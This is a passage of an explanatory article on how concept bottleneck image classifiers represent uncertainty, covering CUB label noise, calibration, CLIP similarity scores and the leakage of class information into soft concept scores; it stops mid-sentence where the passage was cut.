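# Representing uncertainty in concept-based interpretable vision models

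## How concept bottleneck models work and where uncertainty enters

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two stages. It first estimates whether each of a list of human-readable concepts, such as "yellow crown" or "black wing", applies to the image, and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. This lets a person inspect and correct the estimates behind a prediction. For example, if a model detects a bone spur in a knee x-ray and a radiologist disagrees, the radiologist can change that value and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

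Researchers were already classifying faces and animals by named attributes in 2009. End-to-end neural networks, which go straight from pixels to class, later overtook this approach in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) then showed that a modern network with a concept layer could come close to end-to-end accuracy. The field has grown quickly since, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers, 50 of them from 2025. Most of the models in its catalogue give each concept one real number, and only five give it a probability distribution. From a single number, a reader can't tell whether a middling value comes from an obstructed view, a doubtful training label or a network that has seen too few similar images.

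### One photograph, from pixels to species

Take a photograph of a small bird on a twig, with its yellow crown in plain view and its legs behind leaves. Koh and colleagues write the whole model as

y = f(g(x)),

where x is the image, g the concept predictor, f the class predictor and y the predicted class. For birds, g is a large image network with one output unit per concept. Each unit produces a logit ℓ, an unbounded score, and the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit for "yellow crown" is 3.0 and the logit for "grey legs" is 0.2. The probabilities are then 0.95 and 0.55.

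The class predictor for birds is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every concept value by a learned weight and adds up the products, and a softmax converts the totals into class probabilities. In an example with two candidate species, both have yellow crowns but only species A has grey legs. The weight on "grey legs" is therefore +1 for A and −1 for B, while the weight on "yellow crown" is +1 for both. With the logits as inputs, A scores 3.2 and B scores 2.8, which gives A a probability of 0.60. The choice is close to even, and a reader can trace the uncertainty to "grey legs" because it is the only concept weighted differently for the two species.

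Training such a model takes images that carry both a class label and a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, f learns to predict the species from the true concept labels, and the two meet only at test time. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then fits f on g's predictions. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising, over all training images,

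L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j),

where L_Y penalises a wrong species, L_C penalises a wrong value for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer need not match the concepts at all.

On the bird data, joint training gave a species error of 19.9%, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training; a standard network without concept supervision reached 17.5%. The schemes also differ in how intermediate concept values affect the class prediction. Independent training fits the class predictor only on zeros and ones, so a value such as 0.55 is new to it at test time. Sequential training includes intermediate values, so the predictor can learn which species tend to go with them. Under joint training, the species loss also changes the concept activations themselves, which can cause leakage,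 where an activation carries information that helps to predict the class but is not part of the concept's meaning. All three schemes remain in use, and Knab and colleagues found none dominant.

### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one that a person supplies and recomputes the class. Suppose the photographer remembers that the bird's legs were not grey. If the class predictor takes probabilities, she can enter 0 for grey legs. If it takes logits, as in the sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues, she can't enter the equivalent value, because a probability of 0 corresponds to a logit of minus infinity. They instead set an absent concept to the 5th percentile of its logits over the training images, and a present concept to the 95th.

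How far a correction shifts the class prediction then depends on how widely the training logits spread. If the 5th percentile for "grey legs" is −4, the totals in the example become −1 for species A and 7 for species B, and B's probability rises to more than 0.999. If the 5th percentile is −1, B's probability rises only to 0.88. Koh and colleagues called the procedure ad hoc and suspected it was one reason interventions helped their independent model more than the other two. They also trained a joint model whose class predictor took probabilities. Interventions worked better on that model, but its species error before any correction was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

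Correcting a concept's activation helps only to the extent that the activation represents the concept. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on knee x-rays with λ so low that it mostly fitted the arthritis grade, substituting the true concept values slightly increased the error.

### Vectors, similarity scores and directions

A concept activation need not be a single number from a supervised output unit. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from the image for every concept, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent". A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs a probability p̂ that the concept is present, and the model passes on the mixture

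ĉ = p̂ ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂) ĉ⁻.

The class predictor receives these mixed vectors, one per concept, concatenated. To intervene, a person sets p̂ to 1 or 0. If the model gave "grey legs" a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that the legs are grey, the intervention replaces the mixture of one tenth ĉ⁺ and nine tenths ĉ⁻ with pure ĉ⁺, and no percentile is needed. Training includes random interventions of this kind to prepare the class predictor for them. The vectors can hold far more information about the image than p̂ does, so a person who reads only the probabilities sees less than the class predictor receives.

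Other models don't need concept labels. They use CLIP, a pretrained pair of networks that maps images and texts into the same vector space and places matching images and texts close together. The concept activation is the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, between the vector of the photograph and the vector of a phrase such as "a bird with a yellow crown". Knab and colleagues observe a shift towards this approach, because it doesn't require annotating thousands of images by hand. However, the quality of the activations depends on how well CLIP associates the phrase with the visual feature it describes.

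A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the activation space of a network already trained for another purpose. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes training a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for images that contain a concept from those for images that don't, and using the classifier's weights as the direction.

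### The CUB birds and their labels

The field's standard benchmark is the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid crowdworkers to annotate them. For each photograph, the workers marked 15 body parts, noted whether each was visible, and answered 28 questions covering 312 yes-or-no attributes. The question about belly colour, for example, has 15 options.

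Koh and colleagues found the attribute answers noisy. Each came from one worker who was not a birding expert, and one worker might call a belly red while another called it rufous, a reddish brown. The researchers took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings". They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Later work, such as *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), sorts these 112 concepts into 28 groups, so that a person who names the wing colour sets all the wing-colour concepts at once.

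The vote removes stray errors, but it also removes all variation within a species. Every photograph of a species gets the same list of 112 zeros and ones. The bird on the twig gets its species' leg colour as a training label even though leaves cover its legs, and males and females with different plumage get identical labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledged these exceptions but judged the approximation mostly true. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses class-level labels for the 112 concepts.

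*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the shared class-level labels disagree with the individual photographs. The class-level label matched the worker's answer for the image on about 82% of image–concept pairs. The workers had also rated their certainty in each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Restricting the comparison to answers rated 4 kept about 55% of the pairs and raised the agreement only to about 84%, so hesitant workers do not account for most of the gap. Some of the 18% disagreement comes from worker error rather than wrong class-level labels. For example, one photograph shows only the bird's head but has annotations for its body and tail.

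Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with published concept accuracies. The models of Koh and colleagues matched the class-level labels on about 97% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a predictor that followed the evidence in each image could not get far above 82%, and that higher scores require the model to infer typical attributes from cues to the species. At the extreme, a model could recognise the species and output its listed attributes, scoring 100% without checking any of them in the image. A confident activation for "grey legs" on CUB may therefore mean only that birds of this kind usually have grey legs.

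### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the definitions that most vision papers follow. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observation, which more training data would not remove. If leaves cover a bird's legs in a photograph, they still cover them however many other birds the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which enough data could remove. A network trained on only two examples of a certain juvenile plumage may misjudge the bird's crown even in a sharp photograph, and more photographs of such juveniles would help. The usual CUB split has only 4,796 training images, about 24 per species, so epistemic uncertainty can be considerable. Formally, a distribution over the model's outputs expresses aleatoric uncertainty,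 and a distribution over its weights expresses epistemic uncertainty.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that aleatoric uncertainty also shrinks if one measures something additional, as a second photograph from the other side of the twig would do for the uncertainty about the bird's legs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only by data from a different source, however much more data the original source provides. For example, another million CUB photographs with one leg colour per species would never teach a network to mark hidden legs as unknown, whereas per-image labels might. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the distinction with measures that start from the decision someone has to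 make. The two terms remain useful for concept models as long as "more data" includes better data, because they separate cases that call for different remedies.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives "yellow crown" a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 photographs, and 80 of the birds have yellow crowns, those probabilities are well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between each bin's mean probability and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If only 60 of the 100 birds had yellow crowns, that bin's gap would be 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For a predicted probability of 0.95,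 the squared difference is 0.0025 if the crown is yellow and about 0.90 if it is not.

A model can have a perfect ECE without having a perfect Brier score. If a concept is present in one image out of ten, which is roughly the average for the CUB concepts, a model that outputs 0.1 for every photograph has an ECE of zero but is useless for telling birds apart. Its Brier score is 0.09, where 0 is perfect. Errors in the labels also affect both measures. With class-level CUB labels, a probability of 0.99 for the leg colour of a bird with no visible legs counts as excellent, provided that the species is right.

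### Where uncertainty enters

Uncertainty first enters through the image. Leaves, pose, poor light and low resolution can all hide the evidence for a concept. They usually affect some concepts more than others, so one photograph may show a bird's crown clearly but not its legs.

Uncertainty also enters through the training labels. Workers make mistakes and disagree about whether a color is red or rufous, and voting within each species then replaces their labels for individual images. A network that fits these labels closely reproduces their errors with high confidence. The workers' four-point certainty ratings record some of their doubt, but the standard procedure uses 0-or-1 labels, which leave it out.

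Uncertainty also comes from the model itself. Limited data only partly determine the weights of the concept predictor g, so another training run could give the same bird a different leg-colour score. The class predictor's weights are also uncertain, because it has to learn from a few thousand birds how much leg colour should count for each of 200 species.

Human correction is the last place where uncertainty enters. Koh and colleagues simulated experts with an oracle that always returns the dataset's label, and they called the resulting gains optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species vary. Their treatment of hidden parts is also ambiguous. In the main text, a concept that is not visible keeps the model's prediction, but in the appendix its corrected value is 0. For the bird on the twig, the first rule keeps the guess of 0.55, while the second records that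 the legs are not grey. A birder looking at the same photograph might answer "probably grey", but the percentile rule can't represent that answer because it has only a high setting and a low one.

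## What a single number for a concept can mean

A birder who answers "probably grey" is stating a probability. A model can output an activation of 0.5 for "yellow crown" for reasons that have little to do with probability, even though the number can look like the same kind of statement. How to interpret the activation therefore depends on how the model produced it.

### Five readings of 0.5

If 0.5 is the probability that the crown is yellow, then half of the birds to which the model gives this value have yellow crowns. This reading assumes that every crown is either yellow or not. It still makes sense when the crown is outside the frame, because the bird has a crown of some colour, but 0.5 is then seldom the right value. If nothing else in the photograph gives a clue, the right value is the share of birds with yellow crowns, and most CUB concepts apply to far fewer than half of the images.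 The reading fits an orange-yellow crown less well. The crown is fully visible, so the probability can at most describe how people use the word "yellow", with 0.5 meaning that half of them would call this crown yellow.

Alternatively, 0.5 may measure how yellow the crown is. An orange-yellow crown in a sharp photograph then gets 0.5 without any uncertainty. The shade is unclear in a blurred photograph and not visible if the crown is outside the frame, but a model with one output per concept must still give a number. A reader can't tell whether a 0.5 comes from blur or from a clearly visible in-between colour.

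In a model built on CLIP, a value of 0.5 may be a rescaled similarity between the photograph and the phrase "a bird with a yellow crown". The presence of a bird can raise that similarity, as can yellow plumage elsewhere on the body, so the value may stay high when the crown is out of frame. Blur changes the whole image vector and can shift the similarities to many phrases at once, whatever the colour of the crown.

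A score of 0.5 would indicate a hidden crown only if the training labels used 0.5 for hidden parts. CUB's class-level labels never do, so a crown outside the frame can also get 0.99.

Finally, a network whose output weights are all zero has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every concept in every photograph, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. Training moves the logits away from zero, but nothing in ordinary training brings them back for an unfamiliar bird species. The network may well output 0.95 for such a bird because it shares features with familiar ones. A value near 0.5 is therefore an unreliable sign that the model lacks relevant training.

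### A concept as membership in a set

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give the probability reading a formal basis. They define a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects are all those that satisfy every sentence in the set, and the sentences are all those that hold for every object. For the concept "red", the objects are all the red things under consideration.

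For each concept i, an indicator C_i equals 1 if the object in the image belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. When membership is uncertain, a function of the image x gives its probability:

g_i(x) = P(C_i = 1 | X = x).

C_i is then a Bernoulli variable, a yes-or-no variable with a single probability of being yes. In an example from the paper, an object belongs to "red" with probability 0.9. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) defines *soft concept labels* as probabilities of the same kind, before a threshold turns them into 0 or 1.

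Some concepts have more than two possible values. Barbiero and colleagues note that "digit", for handwritten numerals, has a categorical distribution, with one probability for each of the ten digits, and that "red intensity" may have a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. The bird's crown colour could likewise be a categorical concept, with probability 0.5 for yellow, 0.4 for orange and 0.1 for white, or its yellowness could be a graded concept with a Beta distribution. Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of its probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which suits a visibly orange-yellow crown, while Beta(1, 1) is flat from 0 to 1 and suits a heavily blurred one. Both have a mean of 0.5, so a model that passes on only the mean loses the distinction between an intermediate colour and an unknown one.

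A Beta distribution over a bird's yellowness is a distribution over a property of the bird. Some methods instead place a Beta distribution over the probability that a yes-or-no concept is present, and its width describes how well the evidence determines that probability. The two distributions can have the same curve, so a reader has to know which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

A Bernoulli probability also depends on a population of images. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study models that add a concept layer to a trained, frozen network. They call the layer faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concept labels on the images people will use the model for. The layer's output then equals E[c | x], the expected label given the image, which for a 0-or-1 label is the probability that the concept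 is present.

In one experiment, a concept layer was meant for *Elements*, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, but learned the same concepts from different images, such as abstract patterns, with correct labels. It was right about 98% of the concepts on images like its training images, but only 77% on the shapes. A class predictor trained on its scores still classified almost every shape correctly. Photographs of an unfamiliar species could cause the same kind of failure, and the class accuracy might not reveal it.

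### Why a CLIP similarity is not a probability

Rescaling cosine similarities to between 0 and 1 doesn't turn them into probabilities. CLIP's training only makes each image more similar to its own caption than to other captions, and never compares a similarity with how often a phrase is true.

In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) rescale the similarities for each concept so that the lowest value in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A score of 0.5 is therefore halfway between those two extremes. One photograph with an unusually high similarity would lower the scores of the others, even though nothing in those images had changed. They also found that the similarities for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together across pictures of cats, dogs and cars. As a result, "tail" has a high activation even in photographs that show only a cat's face.

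Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, using parts that are sometimes out of view. They chose pairs of classes and a part, such as a beak or a tail, that is typical of one class and absent from the other. They then compared the average similarity to the part's name across images of the first class with the part visible, images of the first class with the part out of view, and images of the second class.

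On CUB, the average similarity was 15.58 with the part present and 15.61 with it absent, apparently on a scale that multiplies the cosine by 100. The average for the other class was 12.73. The group without the part scored higher than the group with it in half of the comparisons, as expected by chance, and in 40% of the comparisons on photographs of monuments and everyday objects. The similarity thus reflects whether the part is typical of the class much more than whether the image shows it.

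On average, a concept is more likely to be present when its similarity is higher. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) sorted the CUB similarities into bins 0.05 wide and found that its model marked a larger share of concepts as present in the higher bins. However, the model inferred these marks itself, so the result doesn't show that the concepts were visible. With annotated images, one could fit a curve that maps each similarity to the observed frequency of the concept. This could produce well-calibrated probabilities, but they will barely differ between images with and without the concept if the similarities barely differ.

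Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer for the Elements shapes using CLIP similarities as labels. Concept accuracy was 56%, while class accuracy was 99%. Randomly corrupting 25% of the correct labels left concept accuracy at 98%. Random errors largely cancel out during training, but CLIP's errors are systematic, so the concept layer learns them.

### Reading a score against other images: CLIP-QDA

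A similarity score is more informative when the reader knows which values are usual. *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) computed the similarity to "pointy-eared" for images of cats and cars. The histogram had two peaks, one at lower similarity from the cars and one at higher similarity from the cats. The paper modelled each class's scores as a Gaussian and the whole histogram as a mixture of the two.

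With many concepts, each image has a vector z of scores, one per concept. The model assumes that the scores of class c follow a Gaussian with mean vector μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. The covariance matrix records which scores tend to rise together. If p_c is the share of images in class c, Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities:

P(Y = c | z) = p_c N(z | μ_c, Σ_c) / Σ_k p_k N(z | μ_k, Σ_k).

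The means, covariances and class shares come directly from the training images, so fitting the class predictor requires no gradient descent. The name refers to quadratic discriminant analysis, the standard term for this kind of classifier.

Suppose that cats score 0.24 on average for "pointy-eared", with a standard deviation of 0.01, that cars score 0.18 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the two classes are equally common. A new image that scores 0.21 is three standard deviations below the cat average but only one and a half above the car average. Bayes' rule therefore gives "car" a probability of 0.94, even though the score is halfway between the two averages.

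CLIP-QDA also computes the smallest change in one score that would change the predicted class, and divides it by that score's standard deviation in the currently predicted class. In the example, the prediction changes to "cat" at about 0.218, so the score would have to rise by 0.4 standard deviations, as measured among cars. A change expressed this way is easier to interpret than a raw difference of 0.008.

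The resulting probabilities are probabilities of classes. Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret the two peaks as images with and without pointy ears, but this works because cats have pointy ears and cars don't. The 2025 experiment on missing parts suggests that a photograph of a cat with its ears out of frame would probably still fall near the upper peak.

The Gaussian assumption also fails when a concept varies within a class. For images of aeroplanes, the scores for "multi-doored" formed two peaks because an aeroplane can show one door, several or none. The fit worsened as the number of concepts grew. With 20 concepts for architectural styles, CLIP-QDA reached 89% accuracy, compared with 77% for a linear layer on CLIP scores. On ImageNet, with about 5,000 concepts, it reached 60%, compared with 81% for the linear layer.

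### What a distribution can be over

The Gaussians in CLIP-QDA describe how scores vary from image to image. Other methods use distributions to describe other things, and a wide distribution means something different in each method.

| Distribution over | What varies | What a wide distribution for "yellow crown" indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores across a dataset | The photograph | Photographs in the dataset have very different scores |
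| The representation of one image | The vector or logit for that photograph | The photograph is compatible with several crown colours, for example because of blur |
| Model parameters | The weights, for example between training runs | The training data leave the score for this bird open, for example because the species is unfamiliar |
| The estimated concept direction | The direction that stands for the concept, for example when different example images define it | The examples don't settle which direction stands for "yellow crown" |

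CLIP-QDA models how concept scores are distributed across a dataset, but this distribution doesn't express uncertainty about any one image. Each image has a single fixed score per concept, so a blurred image and a sharp one with the same scores get the same class probabilities. ProbCBM instead gives each image its own distribution over vectors.

Uncertainty about the representation, the parameters or the concept direction can produce a spread of scores for one photograph. Someone who knows only that the logit for "yellow crown" has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9 can't tell whether a sharper photograph, more training images or better examples of the concept would reduce the uncertainty.

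### What a distribution adds to one yes-or-no concept

One could object that such a distribution is superfluous for a yes-or-no concept. The crown is either yellow or not, so a prediction needs only one probability. For one concept in one photograph, the objection is correct. If the logit ℓ has a distribution p(ℓ | x), the probability that the concept is present is

P(c = 1 | x) = ∫ σ(ℓ) p(ℓ | x) dℓ,

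the average of σ(ℓ) over that distribution. Two distributions with the same average give the same prediction, however much their widths differ.

The spread of the logits affects this average. A logit of exactly 2 gives a probability of 0.88. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, about two thirds of the logits lie between −1 and 5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.99. Because the sigmoid flattens near 1, the low logits reduce the average more than the high ones raise it, bringing it to about 0.72. However, an ordinary model with a single logit of 0.93 also gives 0.72, so no test of the predictions on this concept alone could tell the two models apart.

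Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, makes the same argument about a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement. Someone who must bet on the next toss with no idea which way the coin might be biased can only bet as though it were fair. Most practice follows this logic. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that even models with distributions over probabilities usually average them before anyone makes a decision.

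The argument assumes that people decide on the averaged probability alone, as if there were no doubt about which model is right. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) calls this *ambiguity neutrality*. A more cautious radiologist might dismiss a lesion only if it is unlikely under every plausible model. She would treat a 0.05 that every model agrees on differently from an average of 0.05 over models whose probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.30, so she would need to see the range.

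Even for someone who decides on averages, the spread can matter once the concept feeds into a nonlinear class predictor. Suppose two species differ only in their crowns, and the linear layer gives the "yellow crown" logit ℓ a weight of +1 for species A and −1 for species B. The softmax then gives A a probability of σ(2ℓ). Both models give the yellow crown a probability of 0.72, but A's probability is 0.87 with the single logit of 0.93 and about 0.74 when averaged over the logits with mean 2 and variance 9. The difference disappears if the class predictor receives only zeros and ones, because for both models A's probability is then 0.72 times its value for a yellow crown plus 0.28 times its value for any other crown.

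A distribution can also link several uncertain outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Under the second, there is a 2/3 probability that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 probability that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the probability of two tails in a row is 1/9 under the first belief and 1/3 under the second. The same difference can arise with two concepts, such as "yellow crown" and "yellow breast", each absent with probability 1/3. If the doubt about both comes from the same colour cast in the photograph, they will be absent together far more often than two independent probabilities imply, and a species with neither can be up to three times as likely.

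Uncertainty about a concept can be correlated across photographs. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) shows that uncertainty about a machine's defect rate increases the variance in the number of defective widgets without changing the expected number. If each of 100 birds independently has a 0.5 probability of a yellow crown, the expected count is 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If the birds instead share one unknown probability with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected count is still 50, but its standard deviation is about 21.

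Finally, spread matters when deciding whether to seek more evidence. Pearl discusses a patient with a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on the incidence at the clinic. A doctor may be unwilling to act on this estimate before asking further questions. If the estimate is still 10% afterwards, she may reasonably order an endoscopy, because more answers would not change it much.

Suppose that 0.5 is the right probability that the bird's crown is yellow, both when the crown is just outside the frame and when it is visibly orange-yellow. If the crown is outside the frame, a second photograph could move the probability close to 0 or 1. A birder who had to say whether the crown is yellow would then be right almost every time instead of half the time. A second photograph of the orange-yellow crown would leave the probability at about 0.5.

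Pearl also considers a patient who refuses to answer any questions. No further answer will change the 10%, but that doesn't make the doctor more confident in it. Similarly, the spread for the hidden crown remains wide even if nobody took a second photograph. Whether to ask for one also depends on whether one exists.

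## Soft concept scores: uncertainty or hidden class information

A *soft* concept reaches the class predictor as a continuous value, such as a probability of 0.55 for "grey legs", while a *hard* concept reaches it as 0 or 1. Soft concepts usually give higher class accuracy. This can be partly because the class predictor takes uncertainty about the concept into account, and partly because the continuous values also carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept.

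### Two uses for the same decimals

In the earlier example, two species have yellow crowns but only species A has grey legs. If leaves hide the legs, a score of 0.55 for "grey legs" lets the class predictor keep both species as candidates, whereas a hard score of 1 would leave only A. This use of the score is legitimate because it follows from what "grey legs" means and how likely they are.

Suppose two other species, C and D, both have yellow crowns that are clearly visible in every photo. A jointly trained model could give "yellow crown" a score of 0.6 for every bird of species C and 0.7 for every bird of species D. Both scores are above 0.5, so they count as "present" and the concept accuracy is 100%. But the class predictor can separate the species with a threshold of 0.65. Someone reading the scores would think the model was slightly unsure whether the crown was yellow, when the scores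 actually encode the species.

Joint training allows this because it minimises the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of 0.6 for a concept that is present gives a concept loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and a score of 0.7 gives 0.36. Scores near 1 would bring the concept loss close to zero, but if no other concept separates the two species and λ is small, the reduction in class loss outweighs the added concept loss. A larger λ pushes both scores towards 1. This may not remove the class information if the class predictor receives logits, since logits of 5 and 7 are still easy to tell apart even though both correspond to probabilities above 0.99.

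Such a code also disrupts interventions. If the model predicts that a species C bird has a yellow crown and the photographer confirms this by entering 1, the value passes 0.65 and the predicted species switches to D.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can persist even when the concept predictor never sees the class labels. Their task was to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The only two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images. Both concepts were therefore absent from every image, so their true labels contained no information about parity.

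The researchers trained the model sequentially, so the concept predictor never saw the parity labels. The class predictor still classified 69% of the test images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two images that lack the concept can lie at different distances, so the score preserves some of the layout of the data. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary most. That component alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy.

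The amount of class information that leaks into concept scores depends on details that seem to have little to do with the concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true labels of three concepts predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy. The outputs of a separately trained concept predictor reached 95.9% when unbounded, but 89.5% when passed through a sigmoid. So even if a concept score predicts the class well, that is only weak evidence that the concept itself is related to the class.

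Missing concepts make leakage worse. In a third experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two. A network given the true labels for those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. A jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

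### Separating doubt from leakage with dropout

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* illustrates the problem with points on a plane, which form four blobs in its simplest dataset. Only the two upper blobs have the concept. The upper and lower pairs each contain one blob from each class, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the class. But the soft score increases with height, and from bottom to top the blobs belong to classes 0, 1, 0 and 1. A class predictor given the score can therefore identify which blob a point came from, and hence its class.

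In another dataset, uncertainty about the concept helps predict the class. The points of class 1 form two separate blobs, one with the concept and one without. In class 0, the two blobs lie on top of each other, so a point's position doesn't show whether the concept is present. A model can identify class 0 from uncertain soft scores, but not from hard scores, which omit the uncertainty.

The paper's remedy is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting. Normally it stops at prediction time, but in the Monte Carlo version it continues. The same image passes through the network many times with different neurons switched off, so the results vary. The paper converts each result to 0 or 1 before averaging. If 62 of 100 passes give 1, the concept value is 0.62. If all 100 passes give 1, the value is exactly 1, whether the point lies just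 beyond the disputed region or far from it.

To check whether the concept values contained any class information, the paper used a simple classifier that predicts the majority class among the three training points with the most similar values. Its accuracies were as follows.

| Synthetic data | Soft scores | Hard scores | Hard scores averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept clear but unrelated to the class | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
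| Concept absent from every point | 0.981 | 0.474 | 0.487 |
| Concept impossible to determine in class 0 | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.952 |
| Concept slightly ambiguous for some points | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.595 |

In the first two rows, any accuracy above about 0.5 comes from leakage, and averaging hard scores removes it. In the third row, averaging recovers almost all the accuracy that thresholding had lost. Averaging soft scores over dropout doesn't have the same effect, because each pass still leaks, and it gave an accuracy of 0.837 on the first dataset.

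The gain in the last row is small. The ambiguous points were meant to belong to one class, so that uncertainty would predict that class. However, the paper's coordinates put the two blobs nearest the concept boundary in different classes, which may explain why uncertainty helped so little. On a version of the digit test, soft scores reached 0.673 and averaged hard scores reached 0.502, so the method also removed leakage from real images. The experiments don't show it recovering useful uncertainty from real images.

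### Averaging over the possible concepts

Doubt can also reach the class prediction without the class predictor ever seeing a decimal. Let c be a complete list of zeros and ones, with one entry per concept. If the class depends on the image only through the concepts, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c) P(c | x).

The concept predictor supplies P(c | x), the probability of each list of concept values, and the class predictor supplies P(y | c), the class probabilities for that list. Suppose only the bird's leg colour is in doubt, and the class predictor gives species A a probability of 0.9 for grey legs and 0.2 for any other colour. If the legs are grey with probability 0.55, species A gets a probability of 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585.

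As the probability of grey legs rises from 0 to 1, A's probability rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.9. For any class predictor, a change from 0.6 to 0.7 in one concept can shift a class probability by at most 0.1. But if a network receives the score itself, the same change can switch it from near certainty in one species to near certainty in another.

The sum can still leak class information that is encoded across many concepts. Suppose joint training gives each of 100 concepts a probability of 0.6 for species C and 0.7 for species D, and the sum treats the concepts as independent. A list then has about 60 ones for C and 70 for D, with a standard deviation of about 5. A class predictor that counts the ones gives the correct species a probability of roughly 0.85. The sum therefore prevents leakage only to the extent that the concept probabilities are accurate.

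The sum also doesn't use uncertainty about the concept as evidence for the class. In the dataset with overlapping blobs, each concept value is equally common in the two classes, so P(y | c) is 0.5 for either value and the sum gives 0.5 for every point. The accuracy of 0.952 came from a class predictor that had learned to assign points with uncertain concept values to class 0.

A similar case would be a species that lives in dense foliage, so that hidden legs make that species more likely. Hidden legs are then real evidence about the species, and using such evidence counts as a benefit in the blob experiments, but they aren't evidence about leg colour. A reader who sees "grey legs: 0.5" would not guess that the 0.5 counted in favour of one species. If leakage means class information that is not part of the concept's meaning, this is leakage too.

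With 112 concepts there are 2¹¹² possible lists, so models approximate the sum by sampling, as the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues does.

### Can hard concepts leak?

Thresholding converts each soft concept score to 0 or 1, which makes the model "hard". In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) hold that hard models cannot leak "by definition". Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier concluded that leakage may be a problem for any form of concept representation.

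Their evidence came from meaningless concepts, made by drawing random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelling each digit image by the side it fell on. With 100 such concepts, soft scores predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy, and the hard versions still reached 78%.

Parisini and colleagues would not call the 78% leakage, because they compare a model's concept values with the true labels. Their *concepts-task leakage* score for concept i is

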